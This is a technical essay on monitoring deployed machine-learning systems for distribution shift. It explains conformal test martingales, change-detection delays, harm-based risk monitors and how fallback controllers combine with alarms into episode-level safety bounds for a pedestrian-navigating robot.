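International standards for satellite navigation also limit the time to alert, which is the delay between the error leaving its permitted range and the warning reaching the pilot. The limit is six seconds for an approach down to 200 feet. The requirement therefore distinguishes one miss from a run of misses, since a brief excess is tolerable if the warning arrives in time for the pilot to abandon the approach. A robot among pedestrians would need a much shorter limit.

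### When an average is enough

Many safety requirements are less strict about specific risk. Pullen, Walter and Enge (2011), in *Integrity for Non-Aviation Users*, argue that cars, buses, trains and ships near shore do not need the conservative treatment that WAAS gives to aircraft. Dropping it would give these users smaller error bounds and make the service available more often. The robot could benefit too, because with a very large circle it might never cross the square.

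Averages also differ in their units. The USAF Center of Excellence for Airworthiness defines the probability of a mishap either per flying hour or per sortie (a single flight). The per-sortie probability is a claim about an episode, although it can still average over easy and difficult flights.

IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems in industry, limits the average probability of failing when needed for systems that act rarely, such as an emergency shutdown, and the average rate of dangerous failures per hour for systems that act often or continuously. At the strictest of its four levels, the limits are one failure in 10,000 demands and one in 100 million hours. The standard also sets requirements for hardware fault tolerance and for how engineers develop and test the system, because a low calculated failure rate does not rule out a design error.

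The risk for rare demands varies around its average. If hidden faults build up at a steady rate between inspections, a demand just before an inspection faces about twice the average risk, which is easy to allow for. ACI's average doesn't limit variation in this way, since a run can have 90% coverage overall and none for several seconds. It also counts misses that have already happened and been offset by extra coverage, whereas the averages in these standards are predictions of dangerous failures, with no credit for being safer than necessary at other times.

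UL 4600, an American standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products, requires a safety case but does not prescribe an acceptable accident rate. Companies must keep checking the safety case's argument against measurements from products in service, and ACI's records could help with this. A working level that keeps falling, or a growing share of infinite circles, would suggest that new crossings no longer resemble the recorded ones, and that the episode guarantee based on those recordings may no longer hold.

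## How a sequential detector decides that the data have changed

A sequential detector tests whether new crossings resemble the recorded ones and raises an alarm when the new data would be very unlikely without a change. Most of the detectors below are versions of the conformal test martingale, which is built from bets on the same ranks that conformal prediction uses to size its prediction sets.

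### Turning prediction errors into bets

According to *An optimality property of the Bayes-Kelly algorithm* (2024), a conformal test martingale consists of a way of scoring observations and a betting strategy. For the robot, the score is still the prediction error, and each pedestrian it meets contributes one error.

The detector converts each new error into a conformal p-value,

p = (number of larger errors + u × number of equal errors) / (number of errors so far),

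where the counts include the new error itself and u is a random number between 0 and 1. If the robot has 99 recorded errors and six of them are larger than the new one, p lies between 0.06 and 0.07. A small p-value means an unusually large error.

If the errors are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. To see why, suppose there are no ties. Then n errors can arrive in 1 × 2 × … × n orders, all equally likely. Each order gives a different list of ranks, where an error's rank is its position by size among the errors up to that point. The first error has one possible rank, the second has two, and so on, so there are as many lists as orders. All the lists are therefore equally likely, and the earlier ranks contain no information about the next one.

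An imaginary bettor starts with a wealth of 1. Before each p-value p arrives, the bettor chooses a payoff function f that is never negative and averages 1 over the interval from 0 to 1. The bettor's wealth is then multiplied by f(p). If p is uniform, the expected factor is 1, so the bet is fair.

One simple bet multiplies the wealth by 2.8 if p is at most 0.1 and by 0.8 otherwise. The bet is fair because 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1. With 99 recorded errors, p is at most 0.1 exactly when the new error falls outside the circle from the split conformal recipe, so the bettor is betting that the circle misses more often than it should.

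The following example uses invented p-values. After four ordinary pedestrians, the wealth has fallen to 0.8⁴, or 0.41. The robot's prediction errors then double.

| Pedestrian after the change | p-value | Factor | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 2.8 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.8 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 2.8 | 2.57 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 2.8 | 7.19 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.8 | 5.75 |
| 6 | 0.05 | 2.8 | 16.1 |
| 7 | 0.36 | 0.8 | 12.9 |
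| 8 | 0.02 | 2.8 | 36.1 |
| 9 | 0.06 | 2.8 | 101.1 |

If the alarm threshold is 100, the detector raises an alarm at the ninth pedestrian after the change.

### Why checking at every step is safe

The threshold comes from Ville's inequality. If a bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and every bet is fair when nothing has changed, then without a change

P(wealth ever reaches 1/δ) ≤ δ.

A threshold of 100 therefore keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm at or below 1%, however long the robot operates.

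If the bettor stops as soon as the wealth reaches 1/δ, the expected final wealth is at most 1, because stopping early cannot make a fair game favourable. The final wealth is at least 1/δ whenever the bettor reaches the threshold, so the probability of reaching it is at most δ.

Ordinary statistical tests aren't valid under this kind of repeated checking. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) simulated a stream of coin flips and computed a standard lower confidence bound for the probability of heads, with a 10% error probability. When they checked the bound once, at a sample size fixed in advance, it was wrong about 10% of the time. When they checked it repeatedly as the data came in, the chance that it had been wrong at least once quickly exceeded 10%. The error rate of a bound based on betting stayed within 10% in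 both cases.

One could instead divide the 10% among all the checks. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried this and got looser bounds than with betting. Dividing the error does not account for successive checks using nearly the same data.

### How long detection takes

After a change, the logarithm of the wealth grows at some average rate per observation, and the alarm comes when it reaches ln(1/δ). The approximate detection delay is therefore

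ln(1/δ) / (average growth in log wealth per observation).

With doubled errors, the simple bet wins 56% of the time, so its growth rate is 0.56 × ln 2.8 + 0.44 × ln 0.8, or about 0.48. For δ = 1%, the delay is 4.6/0.48, or about ten pedestrians.

A better bet would detect the change faster, up to a limit. The highest possible growth rate is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the old one, which is the average information per observation in favour of the new distribution. A bettor achieves this rate by setting f equal to the density of the p-values after the change. Under the bell-curve model, with errors doubled and a long list of old errors, this density is 0.25 × p^(−3/4). The matching bet multiplies the bettor's money by about 44 for a p-value of 0.001, but by only 1.4 for a p-value of 0.1. Its growth rate is 1.61, which reduces the delay to about three pedestrians.

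Since nobody knows in advance what the change will look like, a bettor can divide the starting wealth among several bets. The combined bet is still fair, and with five equally funded bets, the total wealth is never less than a fifth of what the best bet would have made with all the starting wealth. Splitting therefore lowers log wealth by at most ln 5, or about 1.6, which one extra pedestrian makes up for in this example.

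Small changes take much longer to detect. The table assumes the ideal bet and the bell-curve model.

| Growth in errors | Miss rate of the 6-centimetre circle | Information per pedestrian | Approximate delay at δ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 56% | 1.61 | 3 pedestrians |
| 50% | 36% | 0.44 | 10 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.075 | 60 |
| 10% | 15% | 0.019 | 240 |
| 5% | 12% | 0.005 | 940 |

For small changes, halving the size of the change makes the delay about four times as long. Reducing the false-alarm probability adds much less delay, since going from 1% to 0.01% only doubles it.

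### Changes after a long quiet period

These delays assume that the bettor's wealth is about 1 when the change occurs. But a bet that would pay off after a change usually loses money before it. The simple bet lowers log wealth by about 0.1 for each ordinary pedestrian. After 1,000 of them, the wealth is around 10^(−42), and it takes about 200 pedestrians after the change to get back to 1.

The standard remedy is to let new bettors join later. In the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, one joins at every step with a wealth of 1, and the detector raises an alarm when the bettors' total wealth reaches γ. A related procedure, CUSUM, uses only the richest bettor's wealth. With the simple bet and γ = 10,000, either procedure should detect the doubled errors within about 19 pedestrians, even after a long period without a change.

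However, the total money in the game now keeps growing, so Ville's inequality no longer limits the probability of a false alarm. The procedures instead guarantee that the expected time until a false alarm, called the average run length, is at least γ. Because all the bets are fair, the bettors' expected total wealth at the alarm equals the expected number who have joined, which is the expected alarm time. Their total wealth at the alarm is at least γ, so the expected alarm time is also at least γ. CUSUM can't raise an alarm earlier than Shiryaev–Roberts with the same threshold, so it has the same guarantee.

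*Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) explains how these two guarantees differ. If the probability of ever raising a false alarm is below one, some runs never end in an alarm, so the average run length is infinite. A detector with a finite average run length is therefore certain to raise a false alarm eventually. For example, suppose a fleet of 1,000 robots meets 100,000 pedestrians a day. With a lifetime false-alarm probability of 1% per robot, the operator should expect at most ten false alarms ever. With an average run length of 10,000 pedestrians, there could be about ten every day.

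A detector can also have a long average run length and still raise many early false alarms. If it raised a false alarm immediately in 90% of runs and after 100,000 steps in the rest, its average run length would be about 10,000 steps. The restarted detectors that Bhattacharyya and Ramdas propose rule this out, because their probability of a false alarm within the first m steps is at most m/γ.

Restarts can also preserve the lifetime guarantee if all the bettors share a single unit of starting wealth. Bettors who join later must then receive smaller shares. With the weights that Bhattacharyya and Ramdas recommend, a bettor who joins after 1,000 pedestrians receives about 1/48,000 of the total. This adds 10.8 to the log wealth that the bettor needs, so the simple bet takes about 32 pedestrians to detect the change, compared with the original ten and about 210 without restarts.

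### The September 2026 optimality result

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that older conformal detectors can be much slower than necessary. In one of their examples, a martingale without restarts has a delay at least about 9% as long as the period before the change, even though its bet matches the change perfectly. Restarts alone don't always help. A bet on larger scores gains little from a change that moves scores towards the middle of their range, and they show that the delay of the older restart procedures can grow like √γ in such a case.

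Their method therefore also learns which ranks to bet on. It divides the stream into short blocks and records how often each part of the ranking occurs in one block. In the next block, it reorders the ranking so that the parts that were recently most common come last, and bets on high positions. The bets remain fair because the reordering depends only on earlier ranks.

If T is the number of observations before the change and D is the information per observation, the delay is then approximately

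ln T / D with a fixed lifetime false-alarm probability, or ln γ / D with an average run length of γ.

For late changes, no detector with the same kind of false-alarm guarantee can improve on these leading terms, even if it knows both distributions. The result is asymptotic, so the fixed contribution of ln(1/δ) disappears from the first formula as T grows, but it would still matter for a robot that meets a few hundred pedestrians.

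Their simulations test a simpler version with a fixed bet and scoring rule. The data were normally distributed, and their mean jumped from 0 to 1.2. With a lifetime false-alarm limit of 5%, restarts shortened the median detection delay over 50 streams by a factor of up to about 350. The true factor may be larger, because each simulation ended after five times the length of the period before the change, and the martingale without restarts often hadn't raised an alarm by then. The restarted detector was also conservative, raising one false alarm in 1,000 streams of 2,000 observations without a change, where the limit would have allowed 50.

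### When new data hide the change

The ordinary conformal p-value compares each error with all earlier ones, including those from after the change. As post-change errors accumulate, new ones start to look normal, an effect called test-time contamination.

Suppose the robot met 100 pedestrians before its errors doubled and has met 100 since. Right after the change, 56% of new errors were among the largest tenth of the pool. Now half the pool consists of doubled errors, so only about 20% of new errors rank that high, and the simple bet's growth rate has fallen from 0.48 to less than 0.03. If the wealth hasn't reached the threshold by now, it may never reach it.

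Podkopaev and Ramdas saw this kind of failure in simulations of a classifier whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points. When the shift came after 100 observations, only a small fraction of the 50 martingales detected it. When all the data came from after the shift, the martingales did not grow, because the data were exchangeable.

A detector that compares new errors only with a fixed list recorded before deployment can raise false alarms. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) explains that p-values from a shared list are each valid but not independent. With 99 recorded errors, for example, about one robot in six has a true miss rate above 13% by chance. A bettor who learned to exploit a 13% miss rate would raise an alarm after about 1,000 pedestrians, even though nothing had changed.

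Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026), in *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*, keep the fixed list but charge the bettor for its possible inaccuracy. Apart from a scaling factor, their bet multiplies the wealth by

1 + η(p − ½) − |η|ε,

where η is the size and direction of the bet. The penalty ε is a bound on how far the list's estimated distribution function could be from the true one. With n recorded scores and 90% confidence, they can use ε = √(ln 20/(2n)), which is 0.039 for n = 1,000. If the bound holds for a particular list, the probability of ever raising a false alarm with that list is at most the chosen level. With a level of 5%, the overall probability, including the 10% chance of an unlucky list, is at most 14.5%.

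The penalty makes some changes undetectable. If the robot's errors grow by 5%, the average p-value falls from 0.5 to about 0.476. With 1,000 recorded errors, this difference is smaller than the penalty, so every bet loses on average and waiting longer does not help. Detecting the change would take more than about 2,500 recorded errors. This bet also cannot detect a change that leaves the average p-value at 0.5, even if the rest of the distribution changes completely.

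Shaer and colleagues prove that the detector eventually raises an alarm if the change is large enough to overcome the penalty, and they bound the expected delay for such changes. They tested the detector on photographs with 15 types of corruption, such as blur and noise, using an image classifier's uncertainty as the score. It detected the corruptions faster than the standard martingale when it had at least 500 clean reference images, but was often slower with only 100. On one group of subtle corruptions, it raised no alarm within 37,500 images in 9 of its 150 runs, compared with 4 for the standard method.

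*Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) avoids the penalty by calculating exactly how the p-values depend on each other. For example, 99 recorded errors leave 100 gaps, and the first new error is equally likely to fall into any of them. The next error then has a probability of 2/101 of falling into the same gap as the first and 1/101 of falling into each of the others. Bets that are fair under these changing probabilities control false alarms, but only on average over possible reference lists.

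### A monitor without tuning

The conditional martingale of Shaer and colleagues also loses wealth during quiet periods. To limit this, they set small bets to zero, but the best cutoff depends on when the change will come. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, October 2026) presents a version that doesn't need a cutoff.

The method treats the bettor's wealth as a portfolio of three assets. One is cash, which keeps its value. The other two are the largest allowed bets that p-values will rise and that they will fall. An automatic investment rule learns how to divide the money among the three. At every step, the method starts a new portfolio with a share of the initial wealth that was held in cash until then. A portfolio that starts just after a change has therefore lost nothing before the change. The user chooses only the false-alarm level and the confidence level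 for the reference list.

For changes large enough to detect, the delay grows only with the logarithm of the quiet period's length. Liu, Prinster and Orabona also prove that no detector with a lifetime false-alarm guarantee can avoid this logarithmic growth. In their experiments on simulated data and corrupted photographs, a quiet period of 4,000 observations made the median delay of the earlier conditional martingale about nine times as long but hardly changed the delay of their own detector. After quiet periods of 4,000 to 8,000 observations, their detector found the change two to five times faster than the earlier methods.

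### Detecting harm instead of change

Some changes are harmless. If the square becomes quiet and the robot's errors halve, a detector that bets in both directions could raise an alarm after about seven pedestrians, and the robot would stop because its predictions had improved. One response, used in *WATCH*, is to adapt to mild changes and raise an alarm only for harmful ones.

Podkopaev and Ramdas test for harm directly. The user chooses a bounded loss, such as 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and a tolerance for how much its average may rise. Labelled data from before deployment give an upper confidence bound on the original average loss, known as the source risk. As outcomes arrive, the monitor computes a lower confidence bound on the average loss since deployment. This bound is valid at all times simultaneously, again because of a betting or martingale argument. The monitor raises an alarm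 when

lower bound on current risk > upper bound on source risk + tolerance.

If each bound fails with probability at most δ/2, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ. This holds however the data drift, as long as the observations are independent and the average loss so far never rises by more than the tolerance.

One of their experiments monitored the coverage of prediction sets for small photographs. They used 1,000 images to choose the size of the sets and another 1,000 to bound the original miss rate, then added three levels of artificial fog. With a tolerance of five percentage points, only the heaviest fog consistently caused an alarm. In another experiment, a network trained on clean handwritten digits was tested on distorted ones. Shifting the digits was the only distortion that consistently raised its error rate by more than the ten-point tolerance, although to a person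 it looks like one of the mildest.

A conformal martingale is worse at distinguishing harmful shifts from harmless ones. Podkopaev and Ramdas gave it a score based on the classifier's performance and simulated two slow changes in the mix of classes, one harmless and one harmful. The martingale behaved similarly in both cases, because it tests whether the data are still exchangeable and has no benchmark for acceptable performance.

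If a monitor averages the loss since deployment, good early results can hide a later deterioration. Suppose the robot misses 10% of the time for 10,000 pedestrians and 56% of the time afterwards. Even with an exact measure of the average miss rate, the monitor would need about 1,200 more pedestrians for this average to pass 15%. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a version that avoids the long average by starting a new test at every step. But this version guarantees only that the average run length, the mean number of steps before a false alarm, is at least 1/δ. With δ = 1%, this could mean a false alarm every 100 steps on average, so δ would have to be much smaller.

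### Monitoring with few or no labels

The harm test requires the true outcomes. The robot usually sees where a pedestrian went, but a hospital may wait months to find out whether a diagnosis was correct. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train a second model to predict the size of the first model's errors. They use labelled data to find a cutoff above which the predicted error usually indicates a large true error. After deployment, they track the proportion of cases whose predicted error exceeds the cutoff and raise an alarm if it rises too far.

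The second model doesn't have to be accurate. In tests on four datasets, including house prices and bicycle rentals, it explained less than 30% of the variation in errors, but still identified between 40% and 90% of the large ones. On the original data, fewer than 20% of the cases it flagged were false positives. After simulated shifts, the figure was almost always below 25% but sometimes reached 40%.

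Amoukou and colleagues' false-alarm guarantee assumes that flagged cases with small errors don't become more common, on average, than they were before deployment. They found only small violations in their tests, but nobody can check the assumption in operation without labels. Even when the assumption holds, the monitor can still miss harm. If pedestrians look the same as before but start to move differently, the second model's inputs don't change, so its error predictions don't either.

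In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) criticise such assumptions as difficult to validate and instead use a small number of true labels in every round. Another model labels the remaining cases, and the true labels correct its bias. For example, suppose the automatic labels give a miss rate of 12% in 1,000 encounters. In another 100 encounters that people have checked, the automatic labels give 11% and the true labels 16%. The corrected estimate is 12% + (16% − 11%) = 17%.

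This estimate is unbiased even when the automatic labels are poor, so the false-alarm guarantee requires no assumption about their quality. Better automatic labels reduce the estimate's variance, which allows an earlier alarm. But the checked cases must be a fair sample of all cases. If the robot's camera tends to miss the largest errors, the correction will be too small.

### Alarms without a change

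All the false-alarm guarantees depend on a model of "no change", which for conformal martingales is exchangeability. If an engineer fed the robot's error at every tenth of a second into the detector, the errors would violate exchangeability from the start.

Suppose 10% of steps are misses overall, but 70% of misses are followed by another miss. A bettor who had learned this pattern could bet on a miss after every miss and on a success after every success. Log wealth would grow by about 0.13 per step, and the detector would raise an alarm after about 35 steps, or 3.5 seconds, even though nothing in the square had changed. Taking one error per pedestrian solves this problem, but the detector then receives evidence much more slowly.

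Continued learning can also break exchangeability, because a model's errors may gradually shrink even when the world is stable. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) examines how far the exchangeability assumption can be relied on when the monitored model also produces the scores. A fixed scoring model makes the assumption easier to defend, though the robot can still influence the scores through its effect on pedestrians.

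### Silence is not evidence of stability

Ville's inequality limits false alarms but not missed changes, so even a detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. Low wealth can mean that nothing has changed, that the change is small or recent, or that the bettor chose the wrong bets.

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that no detector can remove this uncertainty in general. Suppose a detector limits the lifetime false-alarm probability for every possible stable distribution. If the data change after a fixed number of observations, and the new distribution produces only outcomes that were already possible, there is some chance that the detector never raises an alarm. This is because the stream differs from one drawn entirely from the new distribution only in the observations before the change, and waiting longer doesn't add to those.

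To claim that the robot is still safe enough, an engineer needs separate evidence that puts an upper bound on its failure rate. After 299 independent crossings in a row without a miss, the engineer can be 95% confident that the failure rate was below 1%, provided that it stayed constant. If the football crowd arrived just before the next crossing, those 299 crossings would provide no evidence of its effect.

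## What stopping after an alarm secures

An alarm prevents harm only if it comes in time and the robot then does something safe. A safety claim about one episode therefore has to cover harm before any shift, between the shift and the alarm, and after the fallback starts.

### Adding up the risks of one episode

Suppose the harmful event is that the robot comes too close to a pedestrian. Let h be the chance of this in a crossing without a shift, and s the chance that a crossing contains a shift. Given a shift, let b be the chance that harm comes before the alarm. Finally, let a be the chance of a false alarm and f the chance that the fallback fails once it has started. Then

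P(harm in the episode) ≤ h + s × b + (a + s) × f.

Harm can happen only in these ways, so its probability is at most the sum of their probabilities. The last term includes *a* because a false alarm also starts the fallback.

| Quantity | What can support it | What this still assumes |
|---|---|---|
| h, harm without a shift | Whole-episode calibration | New episodes are exchangeable with the recorded ones |
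| a, false alarm | Ville's inequality | The model of "no change" is right |
| b, harm before the alarm | A calculation for one particular shift | The size of the shift, and how long the robot can be wrong without harm |
| f, failure of the fallback | A separate proof or separate tests | The remaining sensors, the brakes and the surroundings behave as modelled |
| s, frequency of shifts | Records of past operation | The future resembles those records |

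The detector's main guarantee therefore covers only a, which affects safety only to the extent that the fallback is risky. The difficult quantities are b and f.

### The deadline for an alarm

The usual formula gives the average detection delay, but b depends on the probability that the alarm comes in time. *Optimal Sequential Detection of Signals with Unknown Appearance and Disappearance Points* (2021) argues that safety-critical systems should use the probability of detection within a fixed interval instead of the average delay. *Performance Bounds for Finite Moving Average Change Detection* (2017) applies this idea to satellite navigation and counts any alarm after the maximum permitted delay as a missed detection.

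Suppose the robot's errors in one direction, such as along a pavement, follow a bell curve and are independent from step to step. If their spread doubles, the old prediction set misses 41% of outcomes instead of 10%. (The 56% in earlier examples was for errors in two directions.) Suppose also that the detector's only input is whether each outcome is a miss. It has a false-alarm level of 1%, bets optimally for a 41% miss rate, and has a wealth of 1 when the shift begins.

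| Time since the shift | Chance that the alarm has come |
|---|---|
| Half a second (5 steps) | 10% |
| 1 second | 41% |
| 2 seconds | 76% |
| 3 seconds | 91% |

If the robot can tolerate two seconds of sets that are too small, b is 24%. If h is 0.1% and s, a and f are each 1%, the bound is 0.1% + 0.24% + 0.02%, or 0.36%. Without a monitor, the figure would be 1.1% if every shifted crossing eventually ends in harm, so the monitor removes about two thirds of the risk. But if the robot is meant to work in the shifted conditions, s would be 1 under the FAA's reasoning about specific risk, and the bound would rise to about 25%.

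No detector can help if the first error after the shift causes harm and no warning sign precedes it. Until that error occurs, the detector has received only data from before the shift, so the chance that it has stopped the robot is at most its false-alarm level, and b is at least 99%. A detector that bets on misses takes even longer. When an event with a probability of 10% happens, a fair bet can multiply the bettor's wealth by at most ten, so raising wealth from 1 to 100 takes at least two misses. The detector in the table bets less aggressively and needs at least four.

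A monitor can act sooner if it examines the robot's inputs or plans before the robot moves. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) describes a robot arm that switches to a fallback when a learned model predicts that the next actions will spill a bottle. If trajectories are exchangeable, the chance of accepting actions that cause a spill is at most a chosen level α.

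Such a monitor still has to decide on very little evidence. *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection* (Tajer and Heydari, 2026) studies detectors whose alarms count only if they come within a fixed number of observations after a shift. If the alarm must come at the first observation, the best rule ignores earlier values and raises an alarm when the current one is extreme enough. Suppose the signal has a standard deviation of 1 and the rule raises a false alarm once in 100 observations. It then catches the shift at the first observation only 9% of the time if the signal's mean rises by 1, and 95% of the time if it rises by 4.

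With two observations allowed and the smaller rise, Tajer and Heydari's rule succeeded about 19% of the time in the worst case they tested. CUSUM succeeded 10% of the time and Shiryaev–Roberts 2%, because both are designed to accumulate evidence for longer. Tajer and Heydari also prove that a detector can almost always meet a deadline somewhat longer than the delay formula's estimate, provided that the deadline and the estimate are both long. For a fixed short deadline, the chance of success can fall to zero as the limit on false alarms gets stricter.

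### When stopping is itself dangerous

A robotaxi that stops in the road may not hit anyone, but it can keep an ambulance from getting through. *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* (Moon, 2026) reports that the US road safety regulator found a pattern of such interference and demanded a solution from manufacturers. Texas now requires licences and emergency response plans (EMS1, *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents*, 2026). California will penalise companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, 2026).

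A drone has to land somewhere to stop. In *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that suggests avoiding a large fire engine by landing in a car park, a manoeuvre that could send the drone into people or onto a burning building. Their system, FORTRESS, looks for suitable landing places during normal flight. On the drone's hardware, asking a vision-language model for landing places took 5.8 seconds, which is too long to wait after an alarm. With the places already stored, planning a safe route took about 1.3 seconds.

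Even with this shorter planning time, a robot that waited 14 steps for the alarm would spend 13 more choosing its fallback, so the relevant delay would be 2.7 seconds. FORTRESS also takes the monitor as given, so its results concern only f, not b.

The Simplex architecture is a common design for handing over control. As *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains, it combines a high-performance controller that is not fully trusted, a monitor, and a simple safe controller that typically halts the system. The safe controller can recover only from some states, so the monitor has to switch before the system leaves them. This restricts the high-performance controller even when it is working well. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, reduce the restriction by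 working out the recoverable region for the current context and switching among several safe controllers. In their path-tracking tests, the system stayed safe when they injected faults.

### Proving that the fallback will work

Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, combine a monitor with a fallback and give a safety proof for the combination. They study vehicles that use a neural network to estimate their position from camera images, and note that earlier work often assumes a fallback that is always safe. They instead start from a recovery set, a set of states in which the vehicle can remain safe without the network. For a drone, this could be every landed position away from a road.

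At each step, the planner computes a normal plan and a fallback plan that reaches the recovery set using only reliable measurements. The two plans must begin with the same action, so if the alarm comes at the next step, the vehicle has already taken the first step of a valid fallback and can continue with it. The planner also allows for every position error up to a chosen limit. Sinha and colleagues prove that if the error stays within this limit until the alarm, and a valid plan exists at the start, the vehicle always satisfies its safety constraints.

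In a simulation, a drone has to cross an unsafe strip of ground. One planner keeps a landing place on the near side within reach, slows down, and commits to crossing only when it finds a safe route to the far side. A simpler planner that looks for a fallback only after the network fails has to land on the strip. So the fallback has to influence how the vehicle behaves before anything goes wrong.

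The monitor calibrates on unsafe examples instead of normal ones, using a method from *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021). Suppose engineers have 30 recorded situations that became unsafe, each with a score for how safe it looked in advance. By the usual rank argument, a system that warns unless a new situation looks safer than all 30 will miss at most one unsafe situation in 31. In general, a miss rate of ε takes roughly 1/ε unsafe examples.

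Errors at successive camera frames are not independent, so Sinha and colleagues take only one score from each calibration run, at the first step where the position error exceeds its limit. They show that the probability of a safe episode is at least

1 − δ − 1/(n + 1) − TV,

where δ is the chosen missed-alarm rate and n is the number of calibration runs with such a fault. TV is the total variation distance between the conditions at those faults and at new ones. With δ = 5%, 99 recorded faults and unchanged conditions, the probability is at least 94%.

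The control proof makes both h and f zero in the sum at the start of this section, leaving only the risk of a missed alarm. This is a strong result, but it requires an accurate model of the vehicle, bounded disturbances, reliable backup measurements and examples of the failure. If a new kind of failure appears, TV could be large, and Sinha and colleagues note that nobody can bound it tightly without further assumptions.

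They tested the method on a simulated aircraft taxiing down a runway, with braking as the fallback. The network had trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings, but the tests included rain, snow and darkness. After calibrating the monitor on 100 runs, they measured it on 900 new ones. The rate of missed alarms stayed within its bound, and there were almost no false alarms even with a permitted failure rate of 5%. With a permitted rate of 10%, no aircraft left the runway, and more than 80% of the runs that ended in braking would otherwise have failed. The calibration runs included rain, which the network's training images did not, so these results show how well the method handles a shift that engineers have anticipated.

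Another option is to test the whole combination at once. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) runs the complete switching system from random starting states and counts the failures. If none of 1,000 runs fails, its formula gives 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 0.3%. This covers h, b and f together, but only under the conditions of those runs.

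### What false alarms cost

A false alarm always wastes time, and it also reduces safety if the fallback is risky. Suppose shifts are rare, with s at 1 in 10,000, while a and f are still 1% and b is still 24%. Without a monitor, shifts would cause harm in at most 1 crossing in 10,000. The monitor would prevent 76% of this harm, but fewer than one alarm in 100 would be genuine, and the fallback's own failures would cause harm in slightly more than 1 crossing in 10,000, so the robot would be safer without the monitor.

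Requiring very few missed alarms makes false alarms more common when unsafe examples are scarce. Luo and colleagues prove that a warning system that uses only the ranking of scores, with T unsafe examples and a missed-alarm rate of at most ε, has a false-alarm rate of at least 1 − (T + 1)ε. With 30 unsafe examples and ε = 1%, at least 69% of safe situations would cause an alarm.

Good scores reduce false alarms once there are enough unsafe examples. On driving data with 50 to 70 unsafe examples, Luo and colleagues kept the false-alarm rate well below 1% for a target missed-alarm rate of about 5%. For a robot gripper, the same target gave 11% false alarms, and a target of 10% gave 4%. When they replaced the gripper's scores with random numbers, the missed-alarm guarantee still held, but the system raised an alarm in at least 90% of safe cases.

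The guarantee applies to each situation separately, so warnings could still fail in many of a fleet's vehicles at once. Luo and colleagues found little sign of this in their driving data, but they tested on random samples of ordinary driving, which could not contain a fleet-wide shift.

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose measuring a monitor's safety gain, the hazard that remains, and the monitor's availability cost, which is the share of safe situations it wrongly rejects. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, apply these measures to a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They combine three monitors, which check the aircraft's position and attitude, look for unusual images, and look for unusual activity inside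 the network. In their tests, adding fog or blur to the images left the recorded position unchanged, so only the other two monitors could detect the change. But any of the three can reject an image, so adding a monitor can never lower the availability cost.

Other recent monitors control false alarms directly. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) uses successful robot runs to set an alarm threshold that keeps the chance of a false alarm in a new successful run at or below a chosen level. The guarantee requires new runs to be exchangeable with the calibration runs, which is doubtful when the robot gets an unfamiliar task. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) monitors language models that look up documents and gives one false-alarm guarantee for a whole deployment, even if the operator keeps changing the model or the documents. In one test, its monitor raised an alarm for all the harmful shifts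 and none of the harmless ones.

### Both methods on the same two shifts

This comparison of stopping with adapting uses the one-directional errors from before, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005 for ACI and a false-alarm level of 1% for the detector. The large shift doubles the spread of the errors. The small shift increases it by about 6%, which raises the old set's miss rate to 12%. The detector is again given the new miss rate in advance, and the calibration list is long and stays fixed.

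| | Large shift | Small shift |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate of the old set | 41% | 12% |
| ACI's right level after the shift | 0.001 | 0.082 |
| ACI's excess misses before it settles | about 20 | about 4 |
| Detector's steps before the alarm | about 14 | about 2,200 |
| Detector's misses before the alarm | about 6 | about 260 |
| Excess misses among these | about 4 | about 44 |

The ACI figures come from the window identity. The detector's delays come from the delay formula, which uses 0.33 units of information per step after the large shift and 0.0021 after the small one.

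After the large shift, stopping is much better because it avoids the later misses. Both robots have five or six misses in the first 14 steps, since ACI's level has fallen only to about 0.08 by then. But ACI continues through the bad conditions and has about 29 misses after 100 steps, while the other robot has stopped. ACI also has trouble settling at the right level, because a single miss lowers its level by 0.0045, more than four times the right level. It therefore keeps issuing infinite sets.

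After the small shift, adapting is better. The detector takes 3 minutes and 40 seconds on average to raise an alarm, but a crossing takes one minute, so the alarm comes in time in only about 3% of crossings. In the others, the unchanged set causes about 12 excess misses. ACI has fewer than four, although it also has the 60 misses its target allows.

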